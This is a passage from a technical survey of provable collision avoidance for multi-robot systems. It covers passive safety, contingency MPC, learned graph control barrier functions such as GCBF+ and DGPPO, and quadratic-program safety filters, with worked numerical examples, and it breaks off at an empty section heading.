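Bouraine and colleagues therefore settle for passive safety, the guarantee that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. They define a braking inevitable collision state as one in which the robot hits something before it has stopped, however it brakes. Their program, PassAvoid, keeps the robot out of these states:

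1. At each time step, it takes a set of possible controls and works out where each would bring the robot by the next step.
2. It rejects a control if the robot could hit something on the way, given the growing discs around everything that might move.
3. It also rejects a control if the robot would have no safe way to brake from the state it reaches.
4. It picks any control that is left.

At least one option always remains, because the robot starts each step with a safe way to brake and the first piece of that braking manoeuvre passes both tests. A robot at rest meets the definition automatically, so the argument can start with a parked robot and continue step by step for as long as the robot runs.

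The team tested PassAvoid in simulation with no information about where other objects would go. In one test, a large disc forced the robot back towards a fixed block. The robot slowed, stopped, backed away and stopped again next to the block, so it was at rest when the disc hit it. In another test, 22 discs moved through the robot's area without reacting to anything. Some hit the robot, which was at rest each time. PassAvoid looks only one step ahead plus the time needed to brake, and the team acknowledges that it can steer a robot into collisions that a planner that looks further ahead would have avoided.

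If every agent in a group guarantees passive safety, no two of them ever collide, because a collision requires at least one of them to be moving.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, calculated the distance for passive safety and checked the proof with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. For a neighbour with top speed V, and a robot that does not accelerate during the delay, the required gap is

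v²/2a + Vv/a + δ(v + V).

The middle term is the distance the neighbour can cover while the robot brakes. Mitsch and colleagues also define passive friendly safety, in which the robot stops early enough for the neighbour to brake as well. This adds the neighbour's reaction and braking distance. The table applies the formulas to the two corridor examples, with a neighbour that has the same size, speed, delay and braking as the robot. Distances are between centres.

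| What the neighbour does | What the robot can promise | R at 2 m/s and 6 m/s² | R at 4 m/s and 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | No contact | 0.73 m | 3.2 m |
| Brakes at the same time as the robot | No contact | 1.17 m | 6.0 m |
| Never brakes | The robot is at rest on contact | 1.50 m | 8.7 m |
| Never brakes, and the robot reverses | No contact while there is room to reverse | 1.83 m | 11.4 m |
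| Brakes only after the robot has stopped | No contact | 1.93 m | 11.6 m |

In the faster example, a 3 m sensing range is too short even when the neighbour stands still. The two rows for a neighbour that brakes show that reciprocity reduces the range needed. A robot that can count on its neighbour to brake at once needs little more than half the range of one whose neighbour brakes only after the robot has stopped.

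### What corners and blind spots change

A sensor's range limits what a robot can see only where nothing blocks its view. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of the visible area as an object that might start moving towards the robot at top speed. The edge includes the sensor's outer limit and the lines of sight that run past corners. They prove that the robot can ignore everything beyond the edge, because anything hidden must cross it to reach the robot.

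The rule can slow a robot considerably. Suppose a robot in the example room brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s, and people there walk at up to 1.5 m/s. In the open, with 4 m of clear view, the passive safety formula allows 2.4 m/s, well above the robot's top speed. When the robot passes a cupboard whose hidden side begins 1 m from the robot's centre, the limit drops to about 0.56 m/s. Training gives a learned policy no incentive to slow down there if it never includes anyone coming out from behind a cupboard.

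A narrow field of view has a similar effect. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, flew a drone through forests and over snow-covered slopes using a network that worked from camera images. The drone did not crash at average speeds of 3 and 5 m/s. At 7 m/s, it crashed in two of ten flights, both times because it was turning so quickly that an object entered its view very late. Each object was probably well within the camera's range before then, but outside its field of view.

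If a robot has no view behind it, it cannot guarantee even passive safety, because something may hit it from behind while it is moving. Mitsch and colleagues define a weaker guarantee for this case. The robot is responsible for avoiding everything in its field of view, and must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path. Anything that comes from outside that area must avoid the robot. If every agent covers the half-plane in front of it and follows this rule, there are no collisions. Fan and colleagues' robots have exactly this coverage, and do not reverse.

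### A private region for every fallback plan

Passive safety assumes worst-case behaviour from every neighbour. Robots that all run the same program can make stronger assumptions about each other, and recent work shows how they can do this without exchanging messages.

*Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a vehicle plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In contingency MPC, each vehicle makes two plans that begin with the same action. The nominal plan leads toward the goal. The contingency plan brings the vehicle to rest inside a region that no other vehicle's contingency plan may use.

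The region starts out as a disc around the vehicle. Its radius is the sum of the vehicle's own radius, the distance it can cover in one time step and its braking distance after that. A neighbour can work out the disc from the vehicle's position and speed, which it observes. The vehicles then keep their regions apart as follows:

1. As long as two discs do not overlap, each vehicle works out a line midway between them and stores it.
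2. When the discs begin to overlap, each vehicle gives up the part of its disc that lies beyond the last stored line.
3. If two vehicles first detect each other when their discs already overlap, neither has a stored line. Each then stays inside the disc it had one step earlier.

The last rule works only if the earlier discs were separate. Studt and Schildbach ensure this by requiring R to be at least twice the largest possible disc radius. The vehicles were further apart than R at the previous step, so their discs could not have touched.

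Their simulated vehicles have a radius of 0.4 m and a top speed of 3 m/s, brake at 2 m/s², and make a decision every 0.2 s. The largest disc radius is 0.4 + 0.6 + 2.25 = 3.25 m, so R is 6.5 m. The corridor formula gives the same result because it adds the same distances.

The proof that the vehicles never collide resembles the one for PassAvoid. After a vehicle carries out the first action of its contingency plan, the rest of the plan is still valid, so the vehicle always has a safe action available. In the simulation, 50 vehicles crossed a four-way junction without knowing where the others intended to turn. All of them reached their exits, and no two vehicles' centres came closer than 1.03 m, where 0.8 m would mean contact.

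Vehicles that can send each other their plans can also rely on a communication radius instead of a sensing radius. Each vehicle commits to a path that stays within a distance P of where it planned the path and ends in a manoeuvre it can keep up forever. For example, an aircraft that cannot stop ends its path by circling. Before committing to a path, a vehicle checks it against the committed paths of every vehicle in communication range.

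The required communication radius depends on how far each vehicle can still travel. The planning vehicle will stay within P of its present position. A neighbour that committed to its path earlier may now be P to one side of its starting point and still be due to reach P on the other side, so it could end up 2P from its present position. If two vehicles count as colliding at distance d, these two can collide only if they are now less than 3P + d apart. A communication radius of 3P + d therefore reaches every vehicle that could collide with the planning vehicle.

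Simulations of this scheme with up to 128 aircraft-like vehicles had no collisions, but in the most crowded layout 3% of the vehicles did not reach their goals because a group of them blocked one another. Each layout had only five runs, and five runs without a collision are compatible with collisions in up to 45% of runs. The evidence for safety therefore comes from the proof, and the simulations mainly show that the vehicles can still make progress under the restrictions the proof requires.

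### Putting a learned planner inside

In both schemes, a conventional planner proposed where the vehicles should go. The proofs would still apply if a trained network replaced it.

In contingency MPC, the network would propose the next action, and the vehicle would check whether a valid contingency plan could follow it. If none could, the vehicle would continue its previous contingency plan. Studt and Schildbach's proof that vehicles do not collide relies only on the contingency plans, so it would hold for any network, even an untrained one. A policy such as GA3C-CADRL would fit easily because the vehicle could check its 11 actions in order of probability and take the first that passes.

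The scheme with messages needs a whole path to check. Koirala and Campbell's network produces a short plan, which the vehicle could extend with a circle or a stop. A vehicle whose policy outputs one action at a time would first have to simulate its own future decisions to get a path. But the scheme also works for vehicles that cannot stop.

Neither scheme would guarantee that a network reaches its goal. If the network kept proposing actions that fail the check, the vehicle would brake repeatedly. Studt and Schildbach prove that a cost attached to the contingency plan never rises, and that it falls until the vehicle settles at the end of that plan. But once the vehicle is at rest there, the cost can stay the same indefinitely, so two vehicles that block each other would satisfy the condition.

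### Testing the premises

Contingency MPC requires all vehicles' regions to be separate at the start. This is easy to arrange, because a parked vehicle's disc has a radius of 0.43 m, only 3 cm more than its body. A vehicle that joins later must wait until its disc is clear of the others' regions. PassAvoid requires only that the robot start at rest.

**Exact dynamics.** Studt and Schildbach assume that each vehicle moves exactly as its model predicts. If a wet floor reduces braking from 2 m/s² to 1.5 m/s², a vehicle moving at 3 m/s needs 3 m to stop instead of 2.25 m, and may run 0.75 m beyond its region. Engineers can avoid this by using the worst expected braking in the formula, which raises R from 6.5 m to 8 m. Mitsch and colleagues prove their results for any values of speed, braking and delay within stated bounds, and extend them to errors in sensing and steering. A designer can usually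 meet this assumption if the bounds cover the actual conditions, but the vehicles then need a longer sensing range or a lower speed.

Both vehicles must detect each other before their discs overlap, so the shorter of their two sensing radii is the one that matters. A blind corner violates this assumption even if both sensors work perfectly, because two vehicles can approach it at full speed and detect each other only when they are a few metres apart. PassAvoid has a rule for hidden areas, but Contingency MPC does not. The scheme with messages similarly requires that every radio message arrives and that two vehicles in range of each other never change their plans at the same moment. The theorem for GCBF+, a learned policy by Zhang and colleagues, also assumes that R is large enough.

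The premise that all agents follow shared rules is the hardest to meet in public places. Each vehicle computes its neighbours' discs by assuming that they can brake at the rate set in the program and will stay on their side of the line. A cyclist does not know about the line and may cross it. If she rides at 3 m/s towards a vehicle that is also moving at 3 m/s, and the vehicle brakes as soon as it detects her at 6.5 m, it is still moving at about 1.2 m/s when they meet, so it lacks even passive safety. Passive safety would require a detection range of about 8.8 m at these speeds or, with the same sensor, lowering the vehicle's top speed to about 2.2 m/s.

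## Theorems about learned barrier functions and how closely networks meet them

Contingency MPC and PassAvoid keep an agent safe by checking that each action leaves it a way to brake. A barrier function reduces this check to one number, which the agent computes from its observations and must keep nonnegative. Engineers first wrote these functions by hand. Since 2021, several teams have trained networks to produce them and proved that agents never collide if the function meets certain conditions. The trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, and agents that use them do collide.

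### Keeping one number above zero

A barrier function h gives every state a number, which is negative whenever there is a collision. An agent may choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at zero h may not fall at all.

Suppose a robot in the example room drives straight at a wall and can set its velocity directly. Let h be the gap between its front edge and the wall, so that dh/dt = −v. The condition then becomes v ≤ αh, a speed limit proportional to the gap. If α is 1 per second, the limit falls below the robot's top speed of 1 m/s once the gap is less than 1 m, and it is 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m. A robot that starts 1 m away and always drives at the limit is 37 cm from the wall after one second and 5 cm after three, and it never reaches the wall.

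The general proof uses the product e^(αt)h, which changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh). The condition keeps this rate from being negative, so the product never falls. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and if h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

The choice of α matters in practice because agents decide at intervals. With α = 100, a robot 1 cm from a wall is still allowed to drive toward it at 1 m/s. If the robot decides every 0.03 s, it would travel 3 cm before its next decision, so it hits the wall. With a very small α, the robot has to move slowly even when it is far from the wall. Zhang and colleagues varied α between 0.01 and 100 when they trained GCBF+. The results hardly changed between 0.1 and 10, but fewer agents reached their goals at 0.01 and more collided at 100.

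For a double integrator, the gap alone does not work as a barrier function. A robot driving towards a wall at 1 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, so at 0.3 m from the wall it is in an inevitable collision state even though the gap is still positive. The function h = gap − v²/(2a) corrects this by subtracting the braking distance, where v is the robot's speed and a is its maximum deceleration. Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant, and the robot always has a permitted action as long as h is not negative. A barrier function therefore has to be negative in inevitable collision states as well as in collisions.

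### Why engineers began to learn barriers

For two double integrators, Zhang and colleagues describe a hand-designed barrier function, √(4ag) − w, where g is the gap between the agents, a is their maximum acceleration and w is the speed at which the gap closes. It is zero exactly when both agents must brake fully to avoid touching, which is the corridor formula without the reaction delay.

Each pair of agents adds a condition that depends on what both agents do. A central computer can choose all the actions together, but agents that choose separately have to assume something about what their neighbours will do. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, compared central and separate choice in simulation, using a simpler, hand-designed barrier. When choosing separately, each agent assumed that its neighbours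 would head for their goals as if nobody were in the way.

| Agents | Agent safety rate, central computer | Computing time per step | Agent safety rate, separate choices | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 9 ms | 94.5% | 0.5 ms |
| 32 | 100% | 13 ms | 82.0% | 0.6 ms |
| 64 | 100% | 39 ms | 73.4% | 1.0 ms |
| 128 | 100% | 244 ms | 55.0% | 1.6 ms |

The simulation required a decision every 30 ms, and the central computer was far too slow to do this for 128 agents. When its decision interval was lengthened to 250 ms, the agent safety rate fell to 55%. Barriers are also hard to design by hand for agents with complicated motion, such as a drone that must tilt before it can move sideways.

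### Learning the barrier together with the policy

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained two networks at once. One is the policy. The other computes h from an agent's own state and the states of its neighbours. The pair has to meet three conditions:

1. h is at least zero in every starting state.
2. h is negative in every state in which the agent is too close to another.
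3. Wherever h is at least zero, dh/dt + αh is also at least zero when the agents follow the policy.

If every agent meets all three conditions, the argument about the wall applies to each agent separately, and no agents collide. No agent needs information about the whole group. Qin and colleagues compare the barrier to a contract among the agents, because the rate of change of one agent's h also depends on how its neighbours move.

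Training turns each condition into a penalty. For example, the penalty for a sampled state in which agents are too close is max(0, 0.01 + h), which is zero when h is −0.01 or lower. The program computes dh/dt by simulating one short step and dividing the change in h by the step's duration. A fourth penalty, with a weight of 0.1, discourages actions that differ from those of a conventional controller that drives to the goal and ignores other agents. The program adjusts both networks to lower the total penalty, runs the new policy to collect new states, and repeats.

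Qin and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the conditions fail along new trajectories. For suitable networks, the bound shrinks as the number of training trajectories grows. It assumes that the networks satisfied the conditions on all the training data and that the new trajectories come from the same distribution. The second assumption is awkward because every change to the policy changes the trajectories. They argue that the difference between the old and new distributions becomes negligible once repeated training converges, and leave a full analysis to later work. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a percentage.

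The team trained with eight drones, then simulated 1,024 in a maze and reported a safety rate of 97.4%, or 99.6% when each drone also corrected its action during the run. These figures give the average share of time that an agent spends at a safe distance, not the share of agents that stay safe throughout or the share of episodes with a collision. In the better result, the average drone was too close to another for 0.44% of the run. If each such encounter lasted 1% of a run, up to 44% of the drones could have had one.

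Qin and colleagues say that some failures remain because the networks may satisfy the conditions on every training sample but still break them in a state that arises later.

### What happens to h when a neighbour appears

The proof that a barrier function h keeps agents safe requires h to change smoothly. With a limited sensing radius R, h can jump from positive to negative when a neighbour comes within R. Such jumps also distort training. If h drops from 0.5 to 0.3 during a 0.03 s step because a neighbour has entered range, the estimated rate of change is −6.7 per second, and the training program penalises the policy for a drop that came from sensing a new neighbour, not from how the agents moved.

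Zhang, Garg and Fan introduced the graph control barrier function (GCBF) in 2023 to handle agents whose neighbours change. The graph's nodes are the agents and the points where laser beams hit obstacles, and each agent is linked to every node within distance R. Their theorem covered a fixed number of agents, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to any number for GCBF+.

In GCBF+, h depends on the agent and its nearest neighbours, up to the largest number that can fit within R without a collision. To count as a GCBF, it must satisfy dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 for every agent, in every state, when all agents follow their policies. It must also meet two conditions at the sensing boundary:

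- A small movement by a neighbour at distance R or beyond does not change h.
- Leaving out every neighbour at distance R or beyond does not change h either.

Under these conditions, a neighbour enters the calculation with no influence and gains it gradually as it approaches.

The theorem also requires that no two agents overlap and no agent touches an obstacle whenever every agent's h is at least zero. If all agents start with h at least zero and choose permitted actions that vary smoothly enough with the state, they never collide, regardless of how many agents there are.

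The proof divides time at the moments when any agent's set of neighbours changes. Between these moments the sets are constant, so the argument about the wall applies. When a set changes, the boundary conditions keep h continuous, so the next interval also starts with h at zero or above, and the same argument applies again. The proof holds for any number of agents because each h depends only on the agents nearby.

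### How GCBF+ learns its barrier

The penalties resemble those of Qin and colleagues, but the team changed how it labels states and which controller the policy should imitate.

The original GCBF labelled agents as unsafe when their centres were less than two radii apart and as safe when they were more than four radii apart. For the robots in the example room, four radii is 1.2 m, which leaves a gap of 0.6 m between their edges. Two robots driving at each other, each at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s², need a gap of 1 m to stop in time, even without a delay. They would therefore collide from a state labelled safe, where no valid barrier function can be positive.

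GCBF+ labels each state by simulating the current policy for T steps. A state counts as safe if the agent avoids collisions throughout, and as unsafe if the agent is already in a collision. A state that leads to a collision within those steps gets no label, since a better policy might have avoided it. For agents with inertia, the team used 32 steps, just under one second. More agents collided when T was reduced to four. With 64 steps the agents became more cautious, and in that test all of them stayed safe and 98% reached their goals.

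Because the horizon is only one second, a state is labeled safe even if the current policy leads to a collision 1.2 seconds later. The label is wrong if no other policy could have prevented the collision.

The second change is to how the policy learns to reach goals. The original GCBF trained its policy to imitate a conventional controller that ignores other agents. Whenever this controller drove towards a collision, the penalty for deviating from it conflicted with the penalties for danger, and the result depended on how the penalties were weighted. GCBF+ first computes the smallest total change to the controller's actions that satisfies every agent's barrier condition, then trains the policy to imitate the corrected actions, so both kinds of penalty can reach zero together. Computing the correction requires a central computer, but only during training.

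The network combines the neighbours using graph attention with softmax, the same exponential weighting as in Koirala and Campbell's policy. The two boundary conditions hold if a neighbour's weight and its slope both fall to zero at R. Zhang and colleagues plotted the weights in trained networks against distance and found that they approached zero near R, although the training did not enforce this.

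### What happened with a thousand agents

The team trained GCBF+ with eight agents and eight obstacles, then tested it with up to 1,024 agents. Each agent had a radius of 0.05 and a sensing radius of 0.5, in the simulation's units of length. The results are averages over 96 runs across three separately trained policies.

With more than 1,000 agents, the agent safety rate stayed above 80%. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would collide in an average run. Agents also reached their goals less often as the space became more crowded. The team attributes this mainly to deadlock, because GCBF+ relies on the conventional controller to reach goals and that controller cannot resolve blockages. In the largest group of double integrators, about 90% reached their goals in at most ten times the time the conventional controller would have taken.

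The other methods failed differently:

- InforMARL, which learns from rewards, brought nearly all agents to their goals at every density, but its agent safety rate dropped sharply. It can back out of a blockage because arrival earns a reward. Its results were also sensitive to the collision penalty and were good only within a narrow range of values.
- Predictive control also had nearly all its agents arrive, with many collisions. Each agent assumed that its neighbours would keep their current velocity. This worked worst for single integrators, which can change velocity instantly.
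- Hand-made barriers with α = 0.1 were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents arrived. With α = 1 the agents reached the limits of their motors and collided.

The team's computer could not run the last two methods with more than 256 agents. GCBF+ had its clearest lead with car-like agents and realistic drones. Its success rate, the share of agents that arrived without a collision, was 44% higher than InforMARL's with the car-like agents and 45% higher with the drones.

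Zhang and colleagues say a major advantage of GCBF+ is that, unlike reward-based methods, it does not trade safety against performance. Its training penalties do avoid this trade-off, but in a dense crowd some agents stay safe by not reaching their goals, so part of the trade-off remains.

The number of agents is also less informative than their density. In training, eight double integrators shared a square of side 4, so an agent had another within its sensing radius only about a third of the time. With 1,024 agents in a square of side 8, each agent has about 12 neighbours within that radius at once. In another test, the team spread 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles over a square of side 32, so the agents were only twice as dense as in training. More than 98% of them arrived without colliding.

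The 2023 experiments by Zhang, Garg and Fan support the view that adding agents does little harm if each one has no more encounters than before. When they held both the density of agents and the distance each one travelled roughly constant, at least 97.1% of agents succeeded in every setting, including one with 4,096 drones.

### Why agents collide despite the theorem

The theorem applies only to functions that meet its definition in every state, so a collision does not contradict it. Training produces a candidate for such a function and checks it on samples. Suppose the barrier condition fails in one in a million of the states that agents encounter. A run with 1,024 agents and 4,096 time steps contains 4.2 million such states, so it would have about four failures on average. Most might be harmless, because h could be well above zero at the time, but the theorem would no longer rule out a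 collision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that proving the condition for a whole network is difficult, if not impossible.

Scaling from eight agents to any number depends on the same premise. More than 80 discs of radius 0.05 can fit within 0.5 of an agent without touching. The definition requires the barrier condition to hold for every arrangement of them, but an agent in training never had more than seven others around it. The theorem shows that a valid barrier would work for a thousand agents, but not that training with eight produces a valid barrier.

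The boundary conditions do not hold exactly either. Softmax weights come from exponentials, which are never zero, so a neighbour at distance R always has some weight and h always jumps slightly when it appears. Training leaves a margin of 0.02 in the barrier condition, and with steps of 0.03 s, a jump of 0.0006 is enough to use it up. An engineer could easily close this gap by multiplying each neighbour's exponential by (1 − d²/R²)² at distances d up to R, and by zero beyond R. Both the factor and its slope are zero at R, so the neighbour would enter with no influence. The weights could still add up to one because the agent's own goal is also part of its graph.

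A more serious assumption is that every agent follows the policy. Suppose two single integrators approach each other, h is the gap between them, and α = 1 per second. The barrier condition then limits their closing speed to h per second. If each learns to take half of that limit, it approaches at no more than h/2 per second, and they never touch. If one of them is instead the cleaner from the example room, walking straight at the robot at 1.5 m/s from 3 m away, the robot needs to start backing away when she is 1.5 m from it. If it keeps approaching her at h/2 per second, up to a top speed of 1 m/s, she reaches it after 1.4 seconds. The robot has slowed to a stop by then, so it still has passive safety in this simple case, but a learned barrier does not guarantee even passive safety.

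GCBF+ therefore depends on reciprocity, like other policies trained only among copies of themselves. Slow obstacles that don't run the same policy need not cause many collisions, however. The 2023 tests included obstacles that moved at up to a quarter of the agents' top speed. With 128 agents and 32 obstacles, the agent safety rate remained above 99%, although only 84% of the agents both stayed safe and reached their goals.

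The theorem also assumes a long enough sensing radius. In 2023 the team trained car-like agents with R = 1 and tested them with shorter ranges. Success was no worse at 0.5 but fell at shorter ranges. The test covered one policy and did not determine what range would satisfy the theorem. The agents must also start with h at zero or above, which a random layout does not ensure.

Discrete time steps can cause collisions even with a barrier that has a safety proof and uses no neural network. Zhang and colleagues tested the barrier √(4ag) − w, with agents braking fully whenever they had no permitted action. An earlier theorem guarantees that this combination is safe, but the agent safety rate in simulation was just below 100%. The team suspects this happened because the theorem assumes continuous time. The agents also braked so often that few arrived.

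### Barriers for agents that decide in steps

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removed several of these assumptions. Its method, DGPPO, is designed for discrete time steps. The condition it uses lets h lose only a fraction of its value in one step, so a positive h stays positive. DGPPO also doesn't need equations for how the agents move or a conventional controller that steers them toward the goal.

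Any fixed policy defines a barrier function h. For each state, h is the smallest clearance the agents will ever have if they follow the policy from that state. One step later, the minimum is over the same future with one moment removed, so h cannot decrease while the agents follow the policy, and it therefore meets the barrier condition. A poor policy also has a valid barrier, but h is positive in few states because most states eventually lead to a collision under that policy.

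A network can learn this h by reinforcement learning, much as CADRL's network learned the value of an encounter. When the agents satisfy the barrier condition, training improves their performance on the task. When they break it, training reduces the violation, and a refinement of the method lets it also use information from the safe states. The method penalises violations but does not reward exceeding the requirement. Otherwise, a state that passed could cancel out one that failed by the same amount, and the average would look safe.

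In tests across three simulation engines, DGPPO performed tasks as well as methods that ignored safety and matched the near-100% safety rates of the most cautious methods, using the same training settings throughout. The proof applies to the exact smallest clearance, but the network only estimates that clearance from simulated runs, so the proof does not directly extend to the trained network.

### Certificates that also cover arrival

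A barrier function doesn't bring an agent to its goal, so Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add a second learned function, V, for each agent. V is zero at the agent's goal and positive everywhere else, and the agent reaches the goal if V keeps decreasing.

Requiring every V to shrink all the time would prevent an agent from backing up to let another through. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the limit for one agent depend on its neighbours. For two agents, the conditions might be

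dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

If V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 3, agent 1 may move away from its goal at a rate of up to 1, but agent 2 must approach its goal at a rate of at least 5. Adding the two conditions shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both agents eventually arrive. For larger groups, the team states a condition on the table of coefficients that has the same effect.

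To address unsampled states, one method runs a program after each round of training to search for states that break the barrier conditions. The method adds those states and slightly altered copies to the training data and repeats the process until the program finds none. The conditions include margins for the length of the time step and for errors in the model of how the agents move.

Such thorough checking limits how large the group can be. The team simulated four robots among three obstacles, and lines of vehicles following a leader. Training and checking took 37 minutes for three following vehicles and two hours for six. With 30, it did not finish in the time allowed.

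For longer lines, Zhou and colleagues reuse the networks from the three-vehicle case, which keeps the time at 37 minutes even for 300 vehicles. They justify this with a theorem about groups that have the same local structure. But the theorem as stated matches each vehicle in the new group with a *different* vehicle in the group already checked, so the new group cannot be larger. Going from three vehicles to 300 would require letting many vehicles share one match and separately proving that the condition on the coefficients still holds. The vehicles in a line also keep the same neighbours, while robots crossing a room constantly change theirs.

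## Safety filters at run time and policies trained to do without them

A policy trained with a barrier function can still output an action that violates the barrier condition. A safety filter corrects such actions before the agent carries them out, changing them as little as possible. The safety guarantee then depends on the filter instead of the network, but the filter has to run at every step and can make agents stop. Some researchers now train policies with a filter and run them without it.

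### The smallest safe correction

At each step, the policy proposes an action û. The filter then finds the action u that minimises

‖u − û‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 for every barrier function h.

In the usual models of motion, dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so each barrier excludes all actions on one side of a line, as each neighbour does in ORCA. The filter then selects the remaining action closest to the proposed one. Finding that action is a quadratic program, which an ordinary computer solves in milliseconds.

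Suppose a robot in the example room is 0.3 m from a wall, α is 1 per second, and the policy proposes driving at 1 m/s towards the wall at an angle of 45°. This velocity has components of 0.71 m/s towards the wall and 0.71 m/s along it. The barrier condition permits at most 0.3 m/s towards the wall, so the filter reduces the first component to 0.3 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. If the policy proposes driving away from the wall, the filter changes nothing.

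A safety filter works with any policy, including one written by a stranger. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside users can program robots remotely. The laboratory's filter changes the users' commands only when a collision is imminent.

### Sharing a constraint between two robots

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, designed a filter for double integrators with different acceleration limits. For two robots with limits a₁ and a₂, the barrier function is

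h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)g) − w,

where g is the gap beyond a chosen safety distance and w is the speed at which it closes. With equal limits, this is the barrier √(4ag) − w that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The barrier condition restricts the combined acceleration of the two robots. To let each robot run its own filter, Wang and colleagues divide the constraint in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits. Suppose the limits are 1 and 3 m/s², the robots approach head-on, and h has reached zero. Together they must brake at 4 m/s². An equal split would require 2 m/s² from each, which is more than the first robot can produce, while the proportional split requires 1 and 3 m/s². If each robot satisfies its part, the full constraint holds, so neither filter needs the other robot's planned acceleration as an input.

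Each robot needs the other's acceleration limit, which it cannot observe directly. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) have the robots estimate it from local measurements. Splitting the constraint also relies on both robots reacting. If a robot knows that an obstacle will not react, it can take on the whole constraint, but the formula for this assumes that the obstacle keeps a constant velocity.

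The 2017 paper also gives a distance beyond which a robot can ignore its neighbours. This distance depends on a constant γ, because the team replaces αh in the barrier condition with γh³. For the robots in the example room, with acceleration limits of 1 m/s² and γ = 1, the distance is 3.8 m, just within the scanner's 4 m range. The corridor formula without a reaction delay gives 1.6 m. The robots need the extra 2.2 m because the barrier makes them slow down gradually instead of braking fully at the last moment.

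With 100 robots, a shared filter took 8 ms per step, compared with 238 ms for a central one. But robots with shared filters started avoiding one another earlier and took longer to swap places across a circle.

### When the filter finds no permitted action

Each neighbour adds a constraint, and together the constraints can rule out every action the motors can produce. For example, a robot may have to brake for a neighbour in front and speed up for one behind.

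The barrier above does not make full braking a safe fallback. Suppose a robot in the example room drives at 1 m/s behind another driving at 0.5 m/s, and both can brake at 1 m/s². The barrier permits a gap as small as 6 cm, because the front robot could speed up while the rear one brakes. If both brake fully instead, the rear robot travels 50 cm and the front one 12.5 cm, so they collide unless the gap is at least 37.5 cm. Zhang and colleagues found collisions when they combined this barrier with full braking and attributed them to discrete time steps, but the small gap that the barrier permits may explain some of them.

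Wang and colleagues use a stricter barrier when they need a safe fallback. Each robot has a circle whose diameter is its braking path, and the circles of any two robots must stay at least the safety distance apart. As a robot brakes, its circle shrinks inside the previous one, so braking never violates the rule. In the example, the two robots would have to keep a gap of 50 cm. A robot whose filter finds no permitted action brakes to a stop and waits until one is available.

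In a simulated encounter between two robots, the filter changed their actions for a total of 5.4 s with the stricter barrier, compared with 4.5 s with the original.

### Standstills that a filter creates

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that a barrier condition can stop a robot permanently, even when the robot is a single integrator facing one round obstacle. Their controller combines the barrier condition with a softer requirement to keep reducing V, a measure of the distance to the goal. The robot stops at the obstacle's edge if the direction that reduces V fastest points straight into the obstacle, because the barrier condition forbids that movement.

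Whether the robot remains there depends on how V changes along the edge. In the example from Reis and colleagues, the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and its centre is 3 from the goal, so a robot directly behind it is 4.5 from the goal. If V treats all directions equally, a small step to either side reduces V, and even a tiny disturbance frees the robot. But they weight the squared sideways distance six times as heavily, so a step to the side increases V and the robot slides back. Even a simulated robot that started far from the obstacle never reached its goal.

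Their fix rotates V around the goal as the robot approaches the edge, so that the fastest way to reduce V never points straight into the obstacle. They prove this removes all standstills at the edge of a convex obstacle. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) finds every possible standstill for a much broader class of systems and proposes another modified program.

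Robots can also block one another. If one constraint stops a robot, Wang and colleagues' method turns its proposed action slightly to the left. If two constraints stop it, the method loosens the left one and tightens the right one. The blocked robots then circle one another clockwise. This does not help a robot that has no permitted action, and the team acknowledges that robots may keep moving without reaching their destinations.

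### A learned policy that guides a planner

Instead of correcting a policy's actions, a planner can treat them as suggestions. Dergachev, Pshenitsyn and colleagues (2025), in *CoRL-MPPI*, combine a learned policy with a planner that samples many possible plans. Every 0.1 s, each robot

1. predicts its neighbours' positions for the next three seconds, assuming that they keep their current velocities;
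2. prepares two plans, one that continues its previous plan and one that follows the policy;
3. adjusts the first three steps of both plans, and the random variation around them, so that a sampled action satisfies ORCA's constraints with a chosen probability;
4. samples 1,000 variations, 30% of them around the policy's plan, and carries out the first action of their weighted average, in which better plans count for more.

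In 1,100 simulated runs with up to 50 robots, the planner and policy together got every robot to its goal without a collision. The planner alone also had no collisions, so the safety came from its constraints. The policy alone had collisions in 97.5% of the runs on a dense grid, but adding it to the planner made the group faster. With the largest groups, the planner alone took about 1.4 times as long to get every robot across a circle and 1.25 times as long in a corridor.

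The guarantee limits the probability of a collision between two robots in a single step. If that limit were 0.1% and the steps were independent, a run of 1,000 steps could end in a collision 63% of the time. The simulated results are much better than such a guarantee would require. However, each robot received the exact position of every other robot at any distance, so the simulations did not test the method with limited sensing.

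### Why removing a filter exposes the policy

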